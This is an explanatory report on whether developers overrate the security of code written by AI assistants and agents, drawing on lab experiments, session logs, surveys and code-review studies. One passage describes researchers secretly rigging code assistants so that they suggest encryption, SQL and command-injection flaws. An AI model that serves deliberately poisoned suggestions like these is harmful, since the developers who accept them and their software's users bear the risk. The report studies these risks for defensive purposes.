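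*SWE-chat* (2026) examined real sessions with coding agents and used Semgrep, an automated scanner, to look for vulnerabilities in the changes that developers saved. "Vibe-coded" changes, which came almost entirely from the agent, introduced vulnerabilities at about 3.8 times the rate of changes written by people alone and 3.2 times the rate of changes written jointly. The agent may not account for all of this difference, because developers chose when to let it write nearly everything. They may have done so more often on quick prototypes or unfamiliar code, where they would have made more mistakes themselves. The scanner's counts also do not show whether the developers believed the code was secure.

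## How developers come to believe that assisted code is secure

The experiments show that many developers call insecure code secure, but not how they form that opinion. Plausibly, a developer asks an assistant for a function without mentioning any security requirement and gets back fluent code that runs and passes the tests. The developer may then take this success as a sign that the code is also safe and move on without opening the documentation.

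No experiment has followed developers through all of these steps, and the evidence is weakest for the step that the explanation depends on most.

| Step | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|
| The request names a function but no security requirement | Experiments and observed work sessions |
| The assistant returns code that works but is insecure | Experiments |
| The developer mainly checks whether the code works | One laboratory experiment, and interviews |
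| The developer reads less documentation | Experiments and interviews |
| The developer concludes from working code that it is secure | Conjecture, with some indirect support |

### Requests that leave security out

In the Stanford and Java experiments, few people mentioned security in a prompt, although both groups knew that it mattered. *From Preventive to Reactive* examines this habit more closely. The researchers recruited 15 professional engineers between November 2025 and January 2026 and interviewed them all about security. They then watched 14 of them do a programming task with Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent, running Gemini 2.5 Pro. The engineers could add a feature to a website, set up a new project or fix a bug in a file upload. None of the task descriptions mentioned security.

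None of the 14 engineers mentioned security in their first prompt. (One passage in the paper gives the number as 12, but the abstract and the main results give it as zero.) They had just been interviewed about security, and some had named the relevant kinds of flaw, so ignorance cannot fully explain the omission. The researchers suggest that a prompt box leads people to describe what the code should do. That is plausible, but they did not test a tool that encouraged anything else.

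Leaving security out of the request matters most if the assistant adds protection only when asked. For *Using AI Assistants in Software Development*, Klemmer, Horstmann and colleagues (2024) interviewed 27 software professionals between July 2023 and March 2024. One said that the assistant stored passwords without hashing (irreversibly scrambling) them unless the user specifically asked for it. Another said that ChatGPT did not include the security steps by default. These are recollections of models from that period, and newer ones may well protect passwords without being asked. But the sessions with Gemini 2.5 Pro show that a later model could still leave out a basic check.

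### A profile that anyone can change

Six of the engineers worked on the website feature, which was an endpoint (an address at which a program accepts requests) for updating a user's profile. According to the job description, each request would contain a user ID, a display name and a short biography. In outline, the obvious solution looks like this:

```python
@app.post("/update-profile")
def update_profile():
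    data = request.get_json()
    db.execute("UPDATE users SET display_name = ?, bio = ? WHERE id = ?",
               (data["display_name"], data["bio"], data["user_id"]))
    return "Profile updated"
```

If Ana changes her biography, the new text appears on her profile. The function also uses a prepared statement, so it is not open to SQL injection. But it accepts whatever ID the request contains, so Ana can send a request with Ben's ID and change Ben's profile. The remedy is to ignore that ID and take the user's identity from the session, the server's own record of who has logged in:

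```python
user_id = session["user_id"]
```

One engineer, P10, immediately noticed this flaw in the generated code. Another, P12, fixed the upload bug and then asked the assistant whether any security concerns remained. The assistant mentioned denial-of-service attacks, in which an attacker overloads a program with requests, and P12 admitted not having thought of them. The other 12 engineers either did not review the code for security or said they were satisfied with code that still contained vulnerabilities.

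Only P10, one of 14 engineers, found an unmentioned flaw by reading the code. That proportion is rough, because the engineers worked on different tasks and only six could have encountered the flaw P10 found. Low stakes may also have made the engineers less careful. P6 was satisfied with the result but said that "in actual job life, I wouldn't be".

The researchers conclude that engineers could come to react to flaws instead of preventing them, and the profile function suggests how. An engineer who writes the function by hand has to decide where the user ID comes from, and may then think about who is allowed to change what. An engineer who receives the finished function must instead notice that the assistant made this decision badly.

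Some engineers described such a change in themselves. P3 said "I become lazy with AI tools" and admitted that he would no longer read code line by line. Others said AI had not made them less aware of security. The only evidence for a change over time is the engineers' own accounts. There is stronger evidence that they left security out of their prompts, because the researchers watched them write the prompts.

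The finding that experience did not predict how well the engineers handled security comes from a weak test. *From Preventive to Reactive* compared engineers who started work before, during and after the spread of AI assistants, but none had more than five years of experience. The paper defines the earliest group as people who started before 2022, yet three of its six members had only two or three years of experience, so they started in late 2022 at the earliest. The result therefore provides little evidence about engineers who spent decades writing code by hand.

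### Checking that the code works

The professionals Klemmer and colleagues interviewed had far more experience, 14.6 years on average, and most did not trust AI-generated code. Almost all said they read it before using it. Many then ran it and fixed what failed, and about half had a colleague review it before merging. Some looked specifically for security problems, but most cared more about whether the code worked, and one did not check security at all. The researchers acknowledge that people may exaggerate their care in interviews, so the actual checks may be weaker.

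Some interviewees thought that the generated code was too small to be dangerous. One said of his small functions that "they don't have security concerns at all". Even short code can be insecure, however, as the faulty four-line path check from the Stanford experiment shows.

*Poisoned ChatGPT Finds Work for Idle Hands* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2023) reports a laboratory study of how developers check code. Of 30 professional developers, 10 used a tool that generated code from a description, 10 used a tool that completed code as they typed, and 10 had no assistant. The researchers had secretly altered both tools to suggest particular flaws. The developers had to encrypt social security numbers, look up students in a database, and find a website's internet address by running a system command. The table shows how many developers' code contained each flaw.

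| Flaw | Code generator | Code completion | No assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed or insecure encryption key | 10 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 4 of 9 |
| Weak encryption mode | 8 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 1 of 9 |
| SQL injection | 9 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Command injection | 7 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 2 of 10 |

Because the tools were rigged, these figures show what developers did when a flawed suggestion appeared, not how often an ordinary assistant leads people to introduce a flaw, in 2023 or now. People with the code generator typically typed a short request, skimmed the answer, checked its logic and submitted the code if the output was what they expected. Four of the 10 said they were not confident that they understood the code.

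C8, a developer using the completion tool, first chose a secure encryption mode. The program then failed with an error unrelated to the mode, and while C8 was trying to fix it, the tool suggested ECB, which C8 accepted. ECB is a weak mode because identical blocks of text always produce identical encrypted blocks, so an onlooker can see which ones match. When another error came up, about the length of the key, C8 also accepted the tool's suggestion of a fixed key, and later explained, "I really believed it would sort me out".

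Eight of the participants who had an assistant, including C8, worked in cybersecurity, and none of them used a secure key. When the researchers raised the general problems afterwards, most of the security specialists knew about them, but few knew the details of safe encryption. They said they had concentrated on making the programs work because time was short. Either the gaps in their knowledge or the lack of time could account for the flaws, and the experiment cannot separate the two.

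### What people miss by skipping the documentation

About half of the professionals interviewed by Klemmer and colleagues said they used AI in place of search engines and online forums. Vukovic and colleagues surveyed 57 people at a technology company in May 2025, and over 65% had previously relied on Google Search for help they now got from an assistant. The Stanford participants with an assistant also relied on it where the control group visited library documentation. The experiment by Oh and colleagues shows why replacing these sources with AI can affect security even when nobody is thinking about security.

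Most people with the code generator skipped the web and started from the tool's answer. G6, who resisted doing so, explained that after seeing a suggestion, "I wouldn't even consider other solutions". Those without an assistant searched for how to encrypt text in Python. Four of them found the same page, whose example used a random key and a secure mode. Two others chose the same mode and said that the official documentation recommended it. On the system command task, eight people without an assistant wrote safe code because they called a standard function and kept its secure default setting.

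These developers did not necessarily know more about security. Several people who used the completion tool also took secure code from the web, but told the researchers they had only been looking for an example that worked. A secure example in the documentation can protect developers even if they never think about security.

The web does not always provide such an example. On the database task, nine of the 10 people without an assistant left their code open to SQL injection. Klemmer and colleagues cite earlier research that found secure code in only 17% of posts on the programming forum Stack Overflow. Whether an assistant makes code less secure therefore depends on what it replaces. In the laboratory, a rigged assistant did worse than good documentation on encryption. A current model that suggests safe password storage could easily do better than an old forum post, which would fit Jost and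 colleagues' results with Gemini.

### From working code to a belief in security

The account so far explains how flaws survive, but a developer can leave a flaw in code without forming any opinion about its security. Overconfidence also requires a belief that the code is secure. The usual suggestion is that this belief arises because people take working code as evidence that the code is good, and assume that good code is secure.

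Some evidence suggests that developers infer that code is secure from how well it works. Oh and colleagues surveyed 238 people, most of them students, about why they trusted or distrusted AI tools. Of the 44 who explained why they trusted code generators, 28 cited how well the code worked. Only three people in the whole survey named security as a reason for distrust. One of the professionals interviewed by Klemmer and colleagues said that because he could not trust the code to be correct, he was not sure he should trust it to be secure. If many developers reason this way, they will trust the security of generated code more as models make fewer functional mistakes, whether or not the code has become more secure.

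The inference is sometimes reasonable, because a thorough functional test can expose a security flaw, as searching for the name O'Reilly does in the joined query. It is unreliable when the test consists of a few ordinary searches.

Other results suggest that people do not simply equate working code with secure code. The Waterloo participants were noticeably more confident that their code worked than that it was secure, though most were still too optimistic about its security.

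The inference alone also cannot explain why an assistant would make people more overconfident, because developers without one run their code too and can draw the same mistaken conclusion when it works. An assistant adds to the problem only if it helps more people get their code working, or if its output looks more convincing than their own. In the Java experiment, Copilot users were more confident only on the task where Copilot helped many more of them finish. This may point to the first possibility, but it could be due to chance.

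Alternatively, many developers may have no opinion about security until a researcher asks for one, and then answer from a general impression of how the work went. An experiment could distinguish these explanations by giving developers the same insecure function, showing only half of them that it passes its tests, and comparing how secure each half thinks it is. None of the experiments described here did this.

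### Automation bias

Psychologists were studying misplaced reliance on machines long before language models could write code. Automation bias is their term for the tendency to let a computer's output replace one's own search for information. Automation complacency is the related tendency to monitor a machine less closely than one should, typically when one has other work to do.

In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had people perform a simulated flight task, some with a computer aid that was highly but not perfectly reliable. Those with the aid did worse at monitoring the instruments. They missed events because the aid did not alert them (errors of omission), and they followed its advice even when it contradicted their training and other instruments that were always right (errors of commission). Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed the research in *Complacency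 and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010) and concluded that experts and novices were both prone to automation bias, and that training and instructions did not prevent it.

According to the literature summary in *From Preventive to Reactive*, the bias tends to grow when a tool performs well on average, and occasional failures then become harder to notice. A developer who has checked 50 suggestions and found no problems has less reason to read the next one carefully, even though it may be flawed.

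Programming has fairly close parallels. C8 replaced a secure encryption mode with a weak one because the tool suggested it, which resembles an error of commission. An engineer who accepts the profile function because the assistant raised no warning may be making an error of omission.

But the people in the flight simulator had other instruments that showed the right answer. A developer looking at the profile function has no such instrument and has to know that the missing check belongs there. When someone overlooks it, the cause may be a lack of knowledge rather than the assistant. In the Java experiment, nobody added the server name check with or without Copilot, so automation bias is not needed to explain that mistake. Automation bias is a better explanation when people have the relevant knowledge and fail to use it only when an assistant is present. To show this, researchers would have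 to test what developers know beforehand and then compare those with and without an assistant.

### Why developers distrust AI code and still ship it

Surveys seem to contradict the idea that developers are overconfident about AI-generated code. ADTmag's *Stack Overflow Survey* (2026) reports that 46% of developers in Stack Overflow's 2025 survey distrusted the accuracy of AI tools, while 33% trusted it. Yet 79% were using the tools that year, up from 44% in 2023, according to Stack Overflow's *A look back before we look forward* (2026).

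The next survey appears to show a dramatic change. In Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2026* (2026), more than 87% of respondents had "some level of trust" in AI output, which the company compares with 31% a year earlier. But the answers on offer in 2026 described the conditions under which people trust AI:

| Answer in 2026 | Share of 14,304 respondents |
|---|---|
| I trust it when I can easily verify the output | 48.0% |
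| I trust it for many tasks, but not important work decisions | 16.3% |
| I trust it for low-risk work tasks only | 16.3% |
| I do not trust it for most work tasks | 12.3% |
| I trust it for many tasks, including important work decisions | 6.6% |
| Not sure, or do not use AI tools | 0.5% |

The 87% figure includes everyone who trusts AI only for low-risk work. Many of those people could have said a year earlier that they distrusted its accuracy, so the rise may be much larger than any change in opinion. The sample is also not random because, as Our World in Data notes, people who often use Stack Overflow are more likely to see the survey.

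The most common answer, given by almost half of the respondents, was that they trust AI when they can easily verify its output. A developer can easily verify that the order search finds Ana's lamps, but verifying that no possible input will reveal Ben's orders is much harder. Someone who follows this sensible-sounding rule can check only the easy part and become overconfident in an insecure query.

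Developers who distrust AI code in general can still be confident in a particular piece of it. The professionals Klemmer and colleagues interviewed distrusted AI code, so they checked it, but most mainly checked whether it worked. After a function passes such a check, a developer may see it as an exception to that distrust.

Experience may also give developers little reason to distrust the security of AI code in particular. Functional errors are common and visible. In the 2025 survey, ADTmag reports, 66% of respondents complained of AI solutions that were "almost right, but not quite". But the interviewees rarely reported actual security problems from AI code. The code may have been mostly secure, or its flaws may still have been undiscovered, and developers couldn't tell which from their experience.

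Developers may also distrust an assistant for reasons other than security. In the laboratory, G10 rejected two of the generator's three flawed answers because he was unsure that the tool was reliable. He added that if he knew such tools worked, he would be "totally okay" with using their code. His caution protected him from the command injection flaw, but he was mainly worried about whether the code would run.

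Some developers ship code without believing that it is secure, which puts the software's users at risk but is not overconfidence. The four developers who doubted that they understood their code submitted it anyway, and a developer under pressure at work may do the same or rely on a reviewer to resolve the doubt.

Oh and colleagues provide a rough comparison between how much developers say they trust AI tools and how they act when using them. In their survey, 51% of those who rated completion tools trusted the code often or always, compared with 12% for code generators. In the laboratory, however, developers with the generator accepted 33 of a possible 40 planted flaws, and those with the completion tool accepted 13. The survey and the experiment involved different people, and the completion tool often made no suggestion because its users had pasted code from the web. Still, the result is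 a reason not to use general trust as a measure of how carefully people check code.

### A similar mistake about speed

Developers can also misjudge how much time an assistant saves them. In the company survey by Vukovic and colleagues, 44 of 57 respondents reported a productivity gain of at least 25%, but nobody measured their actual gains.

In a 2025 trial, METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, measured how AI affected developers' speed. Sixteen experienced developers completed 246 tasks in open-source projects they knew well, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for each task. Beforehand, the developers expected AI to reduce completion time by 24%. Afterwards, they believed it had reduced it by 20%. In fact, tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed.

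METR has since revised its view of AI tools. In February 2026 it published early results from a follow-up trial in which returning developers took an estimated 18% less time with AI and newly recruited ones 4% less, though both results were also compatible with no speed-up. METR considered these estimates unreliable and thought they probably understated the speed-up, because many developers kept tasks out of the trial that they did not want to do without AI. The slowdown measured in 2025 is therefore a poor guide to current assistants. But the newer results do not alter the original trial's finding that experienced developers misjudged, even after finishing their work, whether AI had made it faster or slower.

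The trial did not examine security, so it cannot show that developers misjudge security for the same reason. One possible link is that people judge both by how easy the work felt. In Oh and colleagues' laboratory experiment, the developers with the code generator found every task easier than the other groups did. All 10 rated the system command task "Very easy", but seven left their program open to command injection.

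## What human reviewers catch in code they did not write

In most of the experiments so far, people judged programs that they had at least partly put together themselves. A developer who hands a task to a coding agent may write none of the code and still be responsible for it. That developer is in much the same position as a colleague reviewing someone else's change, so research on code review applies to both. Many developers now work this way. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (2026) cites a 2026 survey of more than 15,000 professional developers in which 68% used coding agents every day at work.

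### What developers do with an agent's code

The sessions in *SWE-chat* come from public GitHub projects whose developers had installed Entire, a tool that logs conversations with coding agents. For each commit (a saved set of changes), Entire records which lines the person wrote and which the agent wrote. The researchers first released the data in April 2026, but the figures below describe the September release, which has almost 18,000 sessions from 589 people. The data may not represent company developers, because these people are early adopters who agreed to publish their sessions, and about 16% of the sessions come from Entire's own project.

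| Who wrote the committed code | Share of sessions | Share of the agent's lines that people committed | New scanner warnings per 1,000 added lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person only | 25.0% | – | 0.12 |
| Person and agent | 33.9% | 55.9% | 0.15 |
| Agent (more than 99%) | 41.1% | 65.0% | 0.47 |

The last group grew from under 20% of sessions in February to over 50% in the months before the September release.

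In sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's agent, people interrupted it or objected to its work on about half of all turns. They objected about as often when the agent wrote nearly everything. Objections included any correction, rejection or report of a failure, so someone who typed "the tests are failing" counted as objecting even if they had not read any code. A language model sorted the messages, and its labels matched those of human annotators in 79 of 100 test cases. The categories do not separate security complaints from other complaints.

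Line-by-line records suggest that people seldom edited the agents' code by hand. Of the lines agents wrote, 59% ended up in a commit. Agents rewrote 8% and people discarded 30%, which leaves about 3% that people replaced with their own code. People kept a larger share when the agent wrote nearly everything. The researchers say this could mean either that the code suited people better or that people checked it less.

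To count vulnerabilities, the team ran the scanner Semgrep on each project before and after every commit and counted the new warnings in the files that the commit changed. Two of Semgrep's rules produced 46% of these warnings, and one of them produced 33%. That rule flags automated build scripts that refer to an outside component by a version label, which the component's owner could later move to different code. This is a real weakness, but a very different one from building an SQL query by joining strings. If people often ask agents to set up build scripts, this rule alone could explain some of the higher rate for agent-written code.

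The rates per line also need to be read with some caution. The overall rate was 0.13, barely above the rate for code that people wrote alone, so commits written almost entirely by agents must have supplied only a few per cent of all added lines, even though they came from 41% of the sessions. The other commits must have been much larger or far more numerous. If a few of those added big batches of copied files, they could have lowered the human rate without anyone having coded more carefully.

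The sessions also cannot show what share of vulnerabilities developers catch, because the researchers counted only the flaws people committed, not the ones they noticed and removed. Measuring that share requires code whose flaws the researchers already know.

### Planted flaws that reviewers missed

The clearest measurements come from two online experiments at the University of Zurich. Both predate the wide use of AI coding assistants, and people wrote all the code, so the experiments are evidence about human reviewers, not about AI.

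For the earlier one, Braz, Fregnan and colleagues (2021), in *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?*, asked 146 people to review a Java change of about 140 lines for managing employees' holidays. Of these, 105 had at least three years of professional experience. The researchers did not say that the study was about security. They gave 80 people a version with an SQL injection flaw, in which the program joined an employee's ID into a query just as the shop's order search did. The other 66 got a version that accepted a number without checking its range. The following Python function is an invented example of the same kind of mistake:

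```python
def request_leave(employee, days):
    if days > employee.days_left:
        return "Not enough leave"
    employee.days_left -= days
    return "Approved"
```

Suppose Ben has three days left and requests −5 days. The function approves the request because −5 is less than 3. It then subtracts −5 from his allowance, which leaves him with eight days. Refusing any number below 1 fixes this.

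After the first review, the researchers told people that the change contained a vulnerability, without saying what kind, and let those who had missed it look again.

| | SQL injection | Unchecked number |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers | 80 | 66 |
| Found it in the first review | 52 (65%) | 14 (21%) |
| Found it only after the warning | 13 (16%) | 7 (11%) |
| Never found it | 15 (19%) | 45 (68%) |

Reviewers were about three times as likely to find the SQL injection as the unchecked number. The paper describes SQL injection as seven times more likely to be found, but that figure is a ratio of odds. Both flaws occur because the program uses input without checking it, and neither needs advanced knowledge to fix. But SQL injection appears in textbooks, and many reviewers said they recognised it because it is so common. To find the unchecked number, reviewers had to think of an attack themselves.

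Braz and colleagues also planted an ordinary bug in both versions, and only 76 of the 146 reviewers found it. Reviewers therefore often missed ordinary problems as well as security ones, though those who knew what SQL injection looks like found it more often than they found the bug. After the warning, eight people who had missed the unchecked number mistook the ordinary bug for the vulnerability, which suggests that a reviewer who has found one real problem may stop looking for another.

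### Telling reviewers to look for security problems

Twenty people found the flaw only after the warning, which suggests that they had the knowledge but had not been using it. *Less is More* (Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues, 2022) tested this directly with 150 reviewers. They reviewed a change of 160 lines of Java for registering users on a website, which had two vulnerabilities. When a database error occurred, the program wrote the failed query to a log file, including the user's e-mail address and unencrypted password. It also hashed passwords with MD5, an old method so fast that an attacker who steals the hashes can try huge numbers of guesses.

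The researchers randomly assigned people to four sets of instructions.

| Instructions | Reviewers | Found the password in the log | Found MD5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about security | 33 | 1 (3%) | 7 (21%) |
| Look for security problems | 41 | 19 (46%) | 25 (61%) |
| The same, with a 22-item checklist | 35 | 16 (46%) | 20 (57%) |
| The same, with a seven-item checklist made for this change | 41 | 19 (46%) | 28 (68%) |

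Counting both flaws together, reviewers found 12% without the instruction and 54% with it, or about four and a half times as many. That is a very large effect for a sentence or two of instructions. The paper's headline figure, that instructed reviewers were eight times more likely to find a vulnerability, is higher because it is again a ratio of odds. The checklists had no detectable further effect, even though both contained items that pointed to the two flaws.

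Reviewers who had no security instruction usually said they missed the flaws because they had been looking at other things, had overlooked the code or did not know enough. Three said that finding the weak hashing was not their job. One of them wrote, "I would assume there would be some separate security assessment." If every reviewer assumes this, several people can approve a change without anyone having checked its security.

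More than half of the reviewers who received the instruction still missed the password in the log. Many who missed the use of MD5 said they lacked the knowledge, which a reminder cannot supply. Each person did only one review, so the experiment cannot show whether the instruction would still work after many reviews.

The reviewers may have done better or worse in the study than they would at work. They had no stake in the code and did not know the project around it, but they had only one short, self-contained change to read. The researchers also removed people who left no comments and did not engage with the follow-up questions. Most people who opened the study's web page never finished, so the final 150 were probably more willing than average to take a review seriously.

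### Experience, confidence and false alarms

Years of professional experience did not significantly predict success in either experiment after the researchers adjusted for other factors. In 2021, people did better if they reviewed code often or said they actively thought about vulnerabilities when writing their own. In 2022, people who reported thinking about vulnerabilities were again more likely to find the password in the log, as were those who spent longer on the review. Only the instructions predicted whether people noticed the MD5 flaw. These analyses included many factors and only about 150 people each, so they could have missed a moderate benefit of experience. Still, they suggest that years of experience are a poor guide to whether someone will notice a flaw.

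Braz and colleagues cite an older experiment as evidence that security reviews are not very effective. In that experiment, 30 hired developers reviewed a small web application with seven known vulnerabilities of three types, including SQL injection. None found all seven, and the more experienced developers were not necessarily more accurate. Developers who reported more real vulnerabilities also tended to report more false ones.

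This last result complicates any comparison of detection rates. One reviewer may find more flaws than another because they understand the code better, or because they are quicker to call things dangerous. A reviewer who raises more false alarms also takes up more of the team's time, since somebody has to investigate each one. Neither Zurich experiment can separate these explanations, because every reviewer received a change with at least one vulnerability, so the rate at which reviewers would have stopped a sound change by mistake can't be calculated. The security instruction may therefore have made people more suspicious of good code as well as bad.

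The experiments provide little evidence about overconfidence in reviewers. Neither Zurich team tested confidence as a predictor of success. A few people in the 2021 experiment reported the opposite problem. They had noticed the SQL injection at first but were not sure enough to mention it until the warning. To find out how often reviewers wrongly believe a change is secure, researchers would have to ask for a rating before revealing the answer, as the experiments on people who wrote the code did.

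### Whether an AI label changes the review

Reviewers might read code more sceptically and catch more problems if they knew that an AI tool had written it. Researchers have tested part of this idea by showing people the same code with and without a label saying that AI wrote it.

In a test at Microsoft in October and November 2025, 447 engineers each reviewed four short pieces of code (Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues, 2026, *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases Code Review*). Each piece came with a message about whether its author had used AI and a label showing the author's rank. The AI message had no detectable effect on reviewers' ratings of the code's quality, readability or security, or on how many comments they wrote.

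Some engineers may not have noticed the message, which was not highlighted. Another likely reason is that 98% of the participants at Microsoft used AI to write code themselves. Butler and colleagues describe an earlier study at a large Chinese technology company in which reviewers rated engineers who used AI as 9% less competent, and this penalty came from reviewers who had not adopted AI tools. Extra suspicion of AI-written code may therefore fade as more reviewers use these tools.

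Reviewers did respond to the author's rank, rating identical code as slightly less secure when the label gave the most junior grade than when it gave a senior one, "Principal". The security rating was one of several secondary measures, but ratings of quality and readability were also lower for the junior label. A senior engineer who submits an agent's work under their own name may therefore get a more favourable review, even if they hardly looked at the code, though the experiment did not test that case.

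Three of the four pieces of code contained planted bugs, but the researchers measured reviewers' opinions and comments, not how many bugs they found. Some reviewers left no comments on code with planted bugs, which suggests that the number found was not high. Partway through the study, the team responded by requiring at least one comment.

Khojah, de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026), in *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, tracked the eyes of 32 practitioners from 20 organisations as they reviewed code. Each reviewed four Python files, averaging 77 lines, in which the researchers had labelled some passages as the work of a fictional AI tool. People had written all the code before AI assistants were available. Reviewers looked longer at a passage when it carried the label, by about 15 seconds, or 60%, for one complex passage of 25 lines. The label made no difference to how far their eyes jumped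 from one resting point to the next, a distance that is usually shorter when people read more closely. Many participants nevertheless said that they had read the labelled code more thoroughly.

Jump length is an indirect measure of care, and Khojah and colleagues did not score how many of the planted faults people found, so the extra seconds may not have led to more discoveries. The interviews help explain why more time may not improve security. Twelve of the 32 participants changed what they looked for, and those who trusted AI more tended to check style and consistency instead of logic. One test manager trusted labelled code more than human code and gave it little attention unless there was time to spare.

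The label also showed the prompt that had supposedly produced the code, and 14 people used it in their review. Seven of them treated it at least partly as a list of requirements and checked whether the code met them. This is a sensible way to catch functional mistakes, but a prompt may not mention security at all, as the sessions with Gemini CLI showed. A reviewer who compares the profile function with such a prompt will find that it updates the profile as requested, and may never check whether the profile belongs to the user making the request.

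An earlier eye-tracking study that Khojah and colleagues cite also found that reviewers looked less at the code and more at the tests when a change was labeled as machine-written. But the usual tests don't catch most of the vulnerabilities described so far.

In real projects, people do discuss AI-written code more during review. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) analysed 278,790 review conversations in 300 open-source projects and found that people exchanged 11.8% more rounds of comments on AI-generated code than on human-written code. They may have been more careful, or the code may have needed more fixing. In *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (2026), agents' pull requests that concerned security drew more than twice as many comments as their other pull requests, and people merged fewer of them. The subject of a security change may remind reviewers to think about attacks,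 like the instruction in the 2022 experiment, while a request to let users edit their profiles contains no such reminder.

### Large changes and many of them

The reviewers in Zurich read a single change of at most 160 lines, but agents can produce far more than that. In a survey described in *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), 140 of 202 developers agreed that line-by-line review could not keep pace with agent-written code. More than half had difficulty with large changes or changes to several files, and 51% found it hard to spot problems in code that looked plausible. When reviewing an agent's code, 63% said they compared the result with the requirements, and 56% said they inspected the diff, which lists the lines added and removed. Because these are self-reports, the survey shows that reviewers feel overloaded but does not measure how many flaws they miss as a result.

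*Does Order Matter?* (2026) examined 330,343 pull requests that changed more than one file, in 182 open-source projects, and traced which files later turned out to contain bugs. Reviewers paid less attention as the number of files grew. Files later in the list were more likely to contain a bug that review had missed, as one would expect if reviewers tire or hurry towards the end.

The risk, however, was lowest for pull requests of around 10 files and higher for both very small and very large ones. Small changes may get only a quick glance because they look harmless, or they may more often be urgent repairs to fragile code. Files with more review comments were no less likely to need a later bug fix. Comments may still help, since reviewers may comment most on the riskiest files, but a long discussion is weak evidence that a file is safe. The study covered bugs in general, and vulnerabilities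 may be harder to notice because they do not disrupt ordinary use.

None of this research varied the size of a change while holding its flaws constant. An experiment could hide the profile function in a change of 50 lines for some reviewers and 1,000 lines for others, and count how many in each group found the missing check. It could also give some reviewers one change a day and others 20. It is reasonable to infer that the amount of code an agent produces affects how well reviewers detect vulnerabilities, but the size of that effect has not been measured.

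### How far the older detection rates apply to AI-written code

No published experiment appears to have compared the share of vulnerabilities that reviewers find in AI-written code with the share they find in human-written code. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) notes that there is limited evidence on how approval decisions differ between the two kinds of code, and *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) calls for controlled studies of fatigue and automation bias in reviewers.

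The Zurich results are the best available starting point for estimating how often reviewers catch security flaws. Detection rates ranged from 3% to 68% depending on the flaw and the instructions, so no single figure can represent human review. To estimate its own rate, a team would need to know which flaws its tools tend to produce and whether its reviewers are looking for security problems.

As models improve, the code reaching reviewers could contain fewer vulnerabilities, but reviewers could catch a smaller share of them. In the experiment by Jost and colleagues, participants using Gemini left fewer SQL injection flaws than those without AI. SQL injection is also the flaw that 65% of reviewers in Zurich found without prompting. If newer models mostly avoid such well-known mistakes, a larger share of the remaining flaws will resemble the unchecked number or the profile that anyone can change.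 In those cases, nothing in the code looks wrong, and the reviewer has to notice that a check is missing. Only 21% of reviewers found the unchecked number.

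## How much an approval lowers the risk

Reviewers who miss many vulnerabilities can still make approved code somewhat safer, because some of the changes they stop are vulnerable. The arithmetic doctors use to interpret a medical test shows how much safer. It uses the base rate *p* (the share of changes that contain a vulnerability before review), the detection rate *d* (the share of vulnerable changes the reviewer stops) and the false alarm rate *f* (the share of sound changes the reviewer stops).

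### Approval as a test

A hypothetical reviewer receives 1,000 changes, of which 440 are vulnerable. With a detection rate of 0.2 and a false alarm rate of 0.1, the reviewer stops 88 of the vulnerable changes and 56 of the sound ones, and approves the remaining 352 vulnerable and 504 sound changes. Of these 856 approved changes, 41% are vulnerable, compared with 44% before the review.

The general formula divides the vulnerable changes that the reviewer approves by all the changes that the reviewer approves:

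risk after approval = p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)(1 − f)]

The table gives the result for several base rates and detection rates, with a false alarm rate of 0.1 throughout.

| Risk before review | After approval, d = 0.2 | After approval, d = 0.5 | After approval, d = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 44% | 41% | 30% | 15% |
| 15% | 14% | 9% | 4% |
| 5% | 4.5% | 2.8% | 1.2% |

The Zurich reviewers' detection rate for the unchecked number was about 0.2, and no group in those experiments reached 0.8 in a first review. The false alarm rate is an assumption, because the experiments could not measure it.

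The formula is simpler in terms of odds. An approval multiplies the odds that a change is vulnerable by (1 − d) / (1 − f), whatever the base rate. For the weak reviewer in the example, the multiplier is 0.8 / 0.9, or 0.89, so an approval lowers the odds by about a ninth. For a reviewer who detects 80% of vulnerable changes, it is 0.2 / 0.9, or 0.22.

When d equals f, the multiplier is 1 and the approval carries no information. This happens when a reviewer approves everything without reading it, since both rates are then zero, but also when a reviewer stops a fifth of changes at random.

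A busy project can get close to this without anyone being careless. Rabbi, Turzo and colleagues (2026), in *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests*, examined 675 pull requests by coding agents in public projects. Maintainers had closed 32% of them without merging, often for reasons such as inactivity or missing tests. If a project closes a third of its pull requests because nobody has time for them, it stops a third of the vulnerable ones and a third of the sound ones. The changes it merges are then no safer on average than the ones submitted, even though it appears to have a detection rate of 33%.

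The formula also covers only a change's first submission, and authors usually resubmit a change that a reviewer has stopped. In the example, if they fix every vulnerability in the stopped changes, the team eventually merges all 1,000 changes, and 352 (35%) are vulnerable. But if the reviewer stopped a vulnerable change because of a variable name and the author corrects only that, the review just delays the vulnerability until the next submission.

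Finally, the risk per approval does not account for the number of changes reviewed. With a base rate of 5% and a detection rate of 0.2, a reviewer approves 40 vulnerable changes for every 1,000 reviewed. If a team uses an assistant to produce three times as many changes and the rates stay the same, it approves 120.

### How often models write insecure code

The base rate of 44% comes from Veracode's *2026 GenAI Code Security Report* (2026), in which models passed 56% of security tasks on average, up from 55% in the company's first report. Veracode gains if people worry about AI-generated code, because it sells tools that scan and repair code. Its press release for the report, *LLMs Are Getting Smarter, But Not Safer* (2026), recommends several of them. Its method is public, though. According to the *Spring 2026 GenAI Code Security Update* (2026), each model completes 80 functions in Java,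 JavaScript, C# and Python, and the requests don't mention security. Veracode's own scanner then checks the code for one of four weaknesses.

The published breakdowns don't quite fit the headline pass rate of 56%. Models specialised for coding passed 51% of tasks and general-purpose models 52%, so an average over both must lie between those figures. The 56% presumably covers a different set of models. Raising the base rate to 49% would make little difference to the argument, since the weak reviewer's approval would lower it to 46%.

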